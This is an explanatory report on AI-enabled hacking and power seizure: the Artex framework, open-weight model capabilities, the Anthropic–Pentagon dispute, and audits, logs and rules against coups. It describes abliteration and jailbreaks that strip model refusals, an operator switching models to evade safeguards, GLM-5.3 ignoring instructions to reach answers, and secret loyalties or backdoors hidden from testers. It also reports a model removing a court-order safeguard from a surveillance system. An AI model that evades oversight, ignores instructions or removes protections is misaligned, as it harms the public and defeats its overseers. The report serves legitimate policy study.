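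A developer using the name Autumn-27 put the source code for the hacking tool Artex on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. The FBI dates the release to July 2026. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* narrows it to late July, but Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) gives August. Misuse began almost at once. By mid-August, an attacker who later broke into South Korean banks had left files from the operation publicly readable online.

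That attacker got into one bank's loan-inquiry service and another bank's employee system. Thefts from South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike suspects a 26-year-old in China and thinks the motive was money, according to *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026).

CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. The next day, the developer denied responsibility for the crimes, made the code unavailable on GitHub and announced that Artex would "no longer be updated".

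On 13 November, the FBI warned that Artex was still spreading through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called Artex Pro. Its alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists victims in finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. In some attacks, the intruders took less than three hours to go from picking a target to gaining privileged access, such as administrator rights.

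The alert also describes an attack through ConnectWise, which sells software for managing computer systems. The attackers tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations connected with its cloud backup service. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attack "enabled access" to all of them, but the FBI's text mentions only attempted sign-ins. Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state. The sign-in attempts peaked at 2,900 a minute, and some reportedly succeeded.

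It is hard to tell whether the withdrawal reduced the use of Artex, because all the published counts were made afterwards. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 Artex consoles (the control panels people use to run it) on the open internet. The security company Censys counted 1,465. About 650 of those were in two blocks of identical machines, which leaves roughly 815 separate installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. Some probably belong to honest testers, and only 155 of the machines were running anything else that Censys classes as a threat. But a careful attacker would hide the console, so there must be more installations than anyone has counted.

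Users will no longer get the developer's improvements to Artex, but other people now maintain their own versions. Censys also found several similar AI hacking frameworks on the same machines, so an attacker who lost every copy of Artex could switch to one of those.

### The model behind the framework

Most attackers connected Artex to cheap Chinese models, according to the security company Check Point, which examined ten installations whose owners had accidentally exposed their databases. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's Flash models appeared most often, while only three of the ten had American models set up. Check Point saw safeguards interfere with only one operator, who was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

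The FBI attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its capability, its low cost, and its lack of observable guardrails when the user describes an attack as penetration testing. If Artex had worked only with Claude, Anthropic could have stopped the attackers it found by closing their accounts. DeepSeek can also close accounts on its own service, but attackers can run its open-weight models elsewhere.

Some attackers did not pay for the model. Amazon found groups that used stolen keys to run Artex, which then searched for more keys to steal.

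These attackers did not always know how to use the access they gained. In one campaign against cryptocurrency businesses, the operator set 292 objectives and left the agents to pursue them on their own. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, but the operator earned nothing. The agents had sometimes mistaken a successful server reply for a successful theft. Artex also produces so much suspicious traffic that it may set off alarms, although a three-hour attack leaves defenders little time to react.

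Anthropic expects that the software around a model will come to distinguish the most dangerous attackers more than the number of hacking techniques they use. It bases this on the Chinese espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025, in which the attackers used fairly ordinary techniques but had an AI agent combine them. On this view, publishing good software of this kind matters most for people who could not have written it. The FBI likewise says that Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once.

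For someone trying to take over a country, Artex's most useful feature may be its skill with neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, because ministries have many of them.

### Why downloaded safeguards come off

Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get the provider's filters and monitoring. The model will still refuse some requests, because training built refusals into its weights, but the downloader can train it further on examples in which it complies until it stops refusing.

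He can also remove the refusals without much training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal calculations. When they erased the pattern, the model answered harmful requests and kept most of its other abilities.

"Abliteration" means removing a model's trained refusals. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it". Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that word, so an attacker rarely has to alter a model himself. Criminals also run altered models privately, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026).

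Public models often have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, did not refuse any of the hacking tasks that the testing company Irregular gave it. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing when the British and American governments tested it. Mindgard took a week to jailbreak an earlier version, Kimi 2.6, which then produced information about terrorism, assassinations and weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot, Kimi's developer, but had received no reply.

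Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, for example by simulating attacks during training so that further training does not easily bring back the dangerous behaviour. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat defences of this kind. An attacker with a copy of the weights can keep changing the attack until it works.

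Filtering the training data has produced better results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and they still lacked much of the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. However, they could use the missing information when the prompt included it.

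Filtering training data works best against narrow, specialised knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. It could keep an amateur from learning about a dangerous virus from an open-weight model. But it would do little to stop a government from using the model to trace its critics, because that takes ordinary programming and reading abilities, which a developer could not remove without ruining the model for everyone.

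### How long withholding helps

Withholding a model keeps its abilities from attackers only until somebody publishes an equally good one. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models overall, based on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. A particular ability may spread faster or slower than that.

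UK AISI measured in two ways how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models in hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the first as a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws and breaking encryption, at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind.

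In the other test, models had to take over a simulated company network of about 20 computers. This required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. UK AISI considers this test weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios, and because a model can fail by lacking a hacking skill or by losing track of a long plan.

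In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The shorter lag gives defenders less time for repairs. Suppose they fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. The share still open after n months is then 0.8^n:

| Lag | Share of flaws still open when a comparable public model appears |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 11% |
| 7 months | 21% |
| 4 months | 41% |

The monthly rate is invented, and a browser maker patches flaws much faster than a ministry does. But at that rate, if the lag falls from ten months to four, attackers with a public model will find almost four times as many of the flaws still open. Even a delay of a few months can be useful. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies the firms that received Mythos early. They disclosed about 120% more flaws compared with Chinese firms, but only about 40% more compared with large firms elsewhere, according to Mediafax's *Modelele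 AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

UK AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Several later tests compared open and closed models directly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* covers two tests of GLM-5.3, by Irregular and Anthropic.

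The testing company Vals ran the network-attack experiment that Wired reported in November. The models had to break into two simulated corporate environments, one of them through another company's network. That month, the security firm A Security published a simpler test, in which models looked for flaws the firm had planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine reported the results of that test in *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

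| Tester | Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US governments | Turning 41 browser flaws into attacks (average score) | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% |
| UK and US governments | The 32-step network attack (average progress) | Kimi K3: 17 steps | Leading US models: 28.5 steps |
| Anthropic | Turning software flaws into working attacks | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos: 14% |
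| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test |
| Vals | Objectives in two simulated break-ins | DeepSeek: 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |
| A Security | Planted flaws found per run | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |

Open-weight models trailed furthest on the hardest tasks. In the browser test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws. In Vals's harder scenario, DeepSeek completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model completed 27, a gap of 19 percentage points, which is more than twice the gap across both scenarios combined. A Security's result is the most favourable to open-weight models partly because its test was easier and left out the restricted hacking models that OpenAI and Anthropic give to vetted defenders.

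Anthropic found GLM-5.3 almost level with a model it was still withholding, which is harder to reconcile with the other results. Anthropic favours tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress how close the Chinese model was. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems.

For many targets, an attacker does not need the best model. Kimi K3, a public model, completed a 32-step attack from start to finish in one of ten attempts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network by themselves. Some public models are also better at such attacks than the cheaper closed ones. In *RangeFactory* (2026), which tested models on 1,148 simulated networks, Kimi K3 completed 55.7% of the attacks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed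 23.5%.

Closed models' lead over public ones still matters for well-defended targets. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger protection. GPT-6 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, at a typical cost of $429, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, that UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave them a better starting position than intended. Even so, Astra could do something its predecessor could not. Astra was released in September, so if public models still lag by four to seven months, one could do the same between January and April 2027.

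The work of Mali's surveillance consultant was mostly software engineering, and the lag in that field may already have ended. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model passed 74.2% of the tasks in a programming test, compared with 74.0% for Opus 5. DeepSeek made this measurement itself, and one benchmark is a poor guide to how a model performs on a project that takes months. But a ruler who wants a database of his critics can probably build much of it without an American company's permission.

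### What a downloader still lacks

Running a downloaded model quickly requires chips with enough memory to hold all its weights. *CTE-Bench* (2026) lists 284 billion parameters for DeepSeek V4-Flash and 1.1 trillion for Kimi K2.5. At one byte per parameter, their weights take up 284 and 1,100 gigabytes. An advanced chip such as Nvidia's B200 has about 190 gigabytes of memory, so V4-Flash needs two chips and Kimi K2.5 needs six, although servers usually hold eight.

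Ten thousand separate copies would need ten thousand times as many chips. But one copy can work on many tasks at once, much as a chatbot serves many customers. Each task then needs only some working memory for its own text. Suppose this takes one gigabyte per agent and the chips are fast enough to keep up:

- Two chips hold DeepSeek's weights with 96 gigabytes to spare, enough for 96 agents. Ten thousand agents need 105 pairs, or 210 chips.
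- Eight chips hold Kimi's weights with 420 gigabytes to spare, enough for 420 agents. Ten thousand agents need 24 servers, or 192 chips.

| Model | Chips for one copy | Chips for 10,000 separate copies | Chips for 10,000 agents sharing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2 | 20,000 | 210 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 80,000 | 192 |

At an assumed $40,000 each, the chips would cost $80,000 or $320,000 for one copy and about $8 million for 10,000 agents. Servers, the building and electricity would be extra. If each agent needed ten gigabytes to read long documents, the last column would be roughly ten times as large, and the newest models may be larger than these two. But an operator could compress the weights, and DeepSeek has been trying to shrink the working memory.

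A colonel with a secret plan could afford one copy, and almost any government could afford 10,000 agents. On these assumptions, the million AI workers in Forethought's calculation would need about 20,000 chips, which would cost $800 million. A rich state could afford that, but most plotters could not. However, the workers would only be as capable as the public model, and Forethought's calculation assumes workers who surpass the best human experts.

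An attacker can also rent the chips or pay someone else to run the model. According to Mediafax, one attempt at Vals's break-in cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. Renting leaves the attacker dependent on another company, which may see what he is doing or cut him off.

The spread of Artex suggests that lack of skill is a smaller obstacle than it was, but the operator still has to notice when the agents are wrong. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory despite being told not to, and still reached correct answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular advises monitoring how such a model works as well as its results. A plotter has particular reason to do so, because an agent that ignores its limits could attack the wrong ministry and expose him.

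Open weights help an established ruler much more than a newcomer who wants to replace him, because the ruler already has police, soldiers and phone records, which the newcomer cannot get by downloading a model.

### The dispute over openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that these models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix flaws. They also wrote that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers.

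The break-in at Hugging Face that month is the best example for their side, because the company had to turn to open-weight models when closed ones blocked its investigation. A closed developer could prevent this by approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do for some. But an organisation that did not expect to need approval may not have it when it is attacked.

Other defenders have had good results with open-weight models. The security company Tenzai used models from Z.ai to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real networks, as Metz describes in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 19 open-weight and seven closed models on tasks involving threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). When the models had enough steps to finish, the best open-weight ones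 matched the best closed ones, one of them at a small fraction of the cost.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Outside researchers can study an open-weight model closely, as Arditi and colleagues did, but what they learned can also be used to switch off the model's refusals. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that open-weight models favour attackers and that developers must judge the risks correctly before release, because they cannot recall the weights.

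Both sides have money at stake, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to a closed model.

The case for openness is strongest in software security, where defenders can use the same model to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. It is weaker for surveillance, because protesters who have the model still cannot stop the police from using it.

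Open weights do protect people against one kind of control, because no company or government can cut off a model that a newspaper, an opposition party or a small country has already downloaded. When good public models exist, the owners of closed ones have less power over everybody else.

The added danger from publishing a model depends on what people can already download. Another model as good as GLM-5.3 would give attackers little they don't already have, but the first public model able to do what Astra did to Zero Energy would give them a great deal, and many organisations would not yet have prepared for it. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests. A developer who is unsure can wait and publish later, but has no way to correct the mistake of publishing too early.

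## Do barriers stop the people who already have access?

Developers build access barriers to keep outsiders away from powerful AI, but Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. A chief executive does not have to steal the company's best model or bypass its safeguards, and a president can demand a version with fewer restrictions. Some measures could restrain these people, but only if someone they cannot overrule enforces them.

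### How barriers can concentrate power

Forethought warns that executives and officials could cite security to demand exclusive access to the most capable AI systems. The head of an AI company might tell his staff that a new model is too dangerous for anyone outside a small group to use. He might be right, but his colleagues would find it hard to tell whether he was sincere. Forethought thinks the most plausible plotters start out wanting much less power, so he could shut others out for good reasons and think of abusing his position only later.

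Staged release, strict security and encryption can together leave very few people with access to a new model. These measures protect the model from thieves, but they also reduce the number of people who could notice what the company's leaders are doing with it.

The danger of withholding a model depends on how fast AI is improving. At recent rates, a company that keeps a model to itself for three months gets three months ahead of its customers. In Tom Davidson's fast scenario, where three years' worth of progress happens in four months, the same delay would put the company's leaders 27 months ahead, assuming nobody outside the company had sped up too. Delaying a release can be useful, as it was in 2026 when it gave Mozilla time to repair Firefox, but this kind of delay could one day give someone plotting to seize power a decisive advantage.

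Publishing the model would end that advantage, but it would also give a better model to intelligence services, propagandists and criminals, who have already misused AI many times. By contrast, only a handful of people run the leading AI companies, and none of them is known to have planned a coup. Publishing the model to guard against a hypothetical plot by those few people could easily do more harm than good.

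Which danger is greater depends partly on the country. An American access barrier can give Malians some protection from their own government, but it doesn't protect Americans from a president or chief executive who already has access.

### Sharing access among several institutions

A developer can also share a model with several independent institutions, rather than publish it or reserve it for a few people. Forethought recommends this for the most capable systems. If the institutions use the model as a service, the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. A legislature's researchers could search for legal loopholes that a president's AI might exploit, and outside auditors could use one model to check the next for hidden loyalties.

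Forethought wants governments to buy AI for military and other critical systems from several suppliers. It also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments should, in its view, avoid merging AI development into one central project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

The independence of these institutions matters more than their number, because ten agencies may all follow the same order if the president can dismiss their heads. Existing programmes have a different purpose. For example, Anthropic chose its Mythos launch partners because they could repair software, and none of them was a court or a legislature.

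In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, announced an earlier agreement that did cover all three branches of government. They would supply Claude Gov, a version of Claude for government, to the executive, Congress and the courts. Six months later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the General Services Administration immediately announced that its AI service for agencies would suspend all of the company's models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these events.

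A legislature that gets its AI through the executive branch could lose access just when it needs to investigate the president. It would be safer with its own contract and technical staff. Even then, good advice from AI would not give it command of the army's machines, a point Davidson makes about an opposition party.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Trump's order arose from a dispute over how far a developer may restrict a government's use of its model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous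 weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the first exclusion with an example. The US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life across the whole population. Amodei argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the exclusion did not protect people in other countries.

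His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more practical. He accepted that they might be critical to national defence but thought current AI was too unreliable to control them. He added that such weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops and needed guardrails that did not yet exist.

Better engineering could make the weapons reliable, but it would also make them more useful for a coup, because a president could use them to replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. A rule meant to prevent coups would have to govern whose orders the weapons follow as well as how often they make mistakes.

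The Pentagon answered that officials accountable to the public should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot both become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A government lawyer also told a court that Anthropic might alter its software if it disliked what the Pentagon was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*.

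Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had proposed allowing exceptions if officials called Anthropic in real time for permission. If so, an unelected executive would have had a say in a military emergency. This objection deserves weight because chief executives are among the people Forethought fears. A fixed, public rule would give them less power than a limit they could waive by phone.

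On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the two limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

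Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results:

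| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | An adversary | Any person |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

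In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair process. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic so broadly for criticising the government. She noted in her order that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

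The appeals court interpreted a broader law that covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied this word to training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that the government could now treat any contractor as a security risk for openly enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked.

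The courts also seem to disagree about what Anthropic can control. Lin found that Anthropic could limit the Pentagon only by contract, and could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model already in use. The appeals court concluded that Anthropic could enforce its limits "through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

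*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court relied instead on the company's power to train the model and, in theory, to supply updates. Anthropic could therefore shape the next version but not control the copy the Pentagon was already running.

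On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

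### What a developer's limit can and cannot do

Anthropic's limits could work only if the Pentagon obeyed them, because the company had no way to check. If an official had used Claude to compile files on American protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

The limits were also narrow, since Anthropic had excluded only weapons that work without human decisions. The Washington Examiner reports that Claude helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, mainly through a system made by Palantir. This does not show that the Pentagon broke the rules, but Claude was already part of a very large military operation while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about what it might be used for next.

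A developer's refusal can eventually stop a government from using a particular model. In November, Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a much wider ban than the two exclusions in Amodei's statement.

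Parts of the government still used Anthropic's technology. Lin's order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration still divided over the company in September.

The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that those suppliers had never raised its concerns. Yet OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon is evidently willing to accept them. How strict they are depends largely on definitions, such as whether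 a model that picks targets for a drone is "directing" it.

Anthropic survived its refusal and went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether Anthropic could have resisted an order to supply Claude without limits.

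The refusal also made the Pentagon's demand public. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges. A president who wanted help with something illegal probably wouldn't put it in a contract, but he might still have to ask the company to remove limits that stood in his way. A public dispute over that request could warn courts and legislators before he had what he needed.

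### Requiring several people to approve

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the measures meant to restrain him. It argues that they are still worth having, because removing some of them requires other people's consent, and because leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. It also wants the rules in place before AI can help much with a coup, because a leader who does not yet know who will hold power has a reason to accept limits on everyone.

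A simple measure is to require two or more people to approve any access to a model's weights, any change to its training, and any use of a version without safeguards. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its weights. Such a rule should make it harder for one employee to steal or tamper with a model. But as with a split encryption key, it restrains a chief executive only if at least one approver works for somebody else.

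Hegseth's action against Anthropic shows how a leader can turn approval into a formality. Under the law at issue in California, he had to consult procurement officials, explain in writing why milder measures would not work, and notify Congress. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic on 27 February and called it final. The four-page memorandum justifying it is dated 2 March, and two senior officials recommended the designation after that.

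The Pentagon later conceded that it had made procedural errors, and Lin ruled against the designation partly because of them. The approval rules therefore had some effect, but only because a judge outside the Pentagon could apply them. Her final ruling came six months after the announcement. Courts can issue temporary orders much sooner, as Lin did, but a coup can succeed within days.

### Logs and audits of internal use

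A developer can record what its staff ask a model to do and let an independent auditor examine the records. These records would be most useful against a plotter who has replaced his employees with AI, because his instructions to the AI might be the only evidence of the plot.

Suppose an auditor reads a random 1% of all sessions, and a plot takes 300 sessions. The chance that the auditor reads at least one of the plot's sessions is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. But a session about drone software or electoral law may look innocent. If the auditor recognises only one in twenty of the plot's sessions as suspicious, the chance of discovering the plot falls to 14%. These figures are invented, but they show why auditors need to connect related sessions as well as read many of them. An AI system could help, provided the people under investigation did not control it.

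Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts in 2026 shows that developers can already search logs at this scale. But the scan was meant to find misbehaving models, and Anthropic's leaders had good reason to support it.

Claude Gov's logging is more limited. The system gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This arrangement keeps military secrets from the company, but it would also protect an official who misused the model, unless an inspector or a congressional committee could read the records.

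Forethought also wants developers to disclose how they use their computing power. An executive might delete a conversation, but would find it harder to explain why a tenth of the company's chips were being used for an undisclosed project.

OpenAI said in October 2026 that it would support a California law requiring annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. A plotter might still have many months to act between audits. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the lawsuit unfair. Whatever the merits of the case, a state attorney general is a useful check because neither the company's leaders nor the president can dismiss him.

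Whoever runs the logging system can switch it off, either entirely or for certain users. To guard against this, the computers could immediately send a copy of each record, encrypted if necessary, to an outside body, which could then treat any gap in the copies as a warning.

### Checks for secret loyalties

An auditor who suspects that a model has a secret loyalty can question it in many invented situations and look for answers that favour one person. The auditor can also study the model's internal calculations, or search its training data and code for the source of the loyalty.

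The Pentagon already tests models before it uses them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies give each new Claude model realistic prompts and compare its answers with answers from people and other models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

Outside tests are good at finding ordinary mistakes, but a secretly loyal model could answer every prompt correctly until the person it served needed its help. When researchers planted narrow loyalties in models, checking the training data worked far better than outside tests, but a company's leaders would try much harder to hide a loyalty they had planted. An auditor would therefore need the developer's training data and code, which the developer could refuse to hand over or alter first.

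Michael's memorandum warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The Pentagon has good reason to worry about this, but it later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Banning one supplier therefore does not solve the problem.

A government also has little reason to screen its AI models for loyalty to its own leader. If a president asked for military AI that put his orders above the law, the Pentagon's testers would be checking that the model did this. Only testers who answered to someone other than the president would treat it as a fault.

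### Published rules on whom a model obeys

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave and whose instructions take priority. Forethought recommends that these documents require models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or insert a secret loyalty. It also recommends that governments adopt a rule that official AI must not serve partisan interests.

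Publishing a model's rules lets outsiders compare its behaviour with the developer's promises, and makes the rules harder to change quietly. If a company deleted a rule against obeying illegal orders, journalists would probably notice and employees would ask why. Nobody has yet tested whether such attention would stop a determined leader.

The published rules may not apply to the models that matter most. The usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection that were off limits to ordinary customers. Anthropic says the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 covers its general-access models, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. To guard against a coup, developers would have to publish at least the rules on obedience for military models, even if they kept the other rules secret.

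An "all lawful uses" rule also affects whom a model obeys, because it lets the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, at least until a court disagrees. That may be acceptable for an office assistant, but it is a poor rule for armed machines in a constitutional crisis.

### Models that refuse to help seize power

In the same constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse, as a soldier or an official might, to help anyone seize or concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

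To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic forbids Claude from ever helping with the most extreme seizures of power, and leaves less flagrant cases to Claude's judgement.

Claude's record in real cases is mixed. It refused to name people as militants in the Central African Republic, but it removed the court-order requirement from Mali's surveillance system. The request looked like a small change to a program, but the change took a legal protection away from millions of people.

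Refusals are likely to work best against a plotter who has to give an openly illegal order, such as an attack on a parliament. They will probably be weakest against an elected leader who dismantles the checks on his power over several years and has a respectable reason for each step. A model could also wrongly refuse a lawful order in a war. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

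Anthropic can train the refusals out of Claude. Under its constitution, Claude should stop helping if someone at the company trains it without authorisation, or if the company's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. But it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining, because a model that fought its developer would be very dangerous if its values turned out to be wrong. An executive who controlled the training process could therefore produce an obedient version, though this would take time and probably some help, which would give colleagues a chance to find out. A government that held the weights could also remove the refusals, much as people do with models whose weights are public.

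The appeals court's ruling gives the US government the easier option of excluding a supplier whose model refuses. Seventeen former national security officials warned that this could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. One company's refusal will not keep more obedient models out of the army as long as a capable competitor is willing to sell them.

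Congress could deal with this by requiring every supplier of military AI to train its models to refuse certain orders, such as to attack courts or the legislature. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A president might ignore such a law, but it would still give generals and contractors a clear legal reason to reject machines built to obey him alone.
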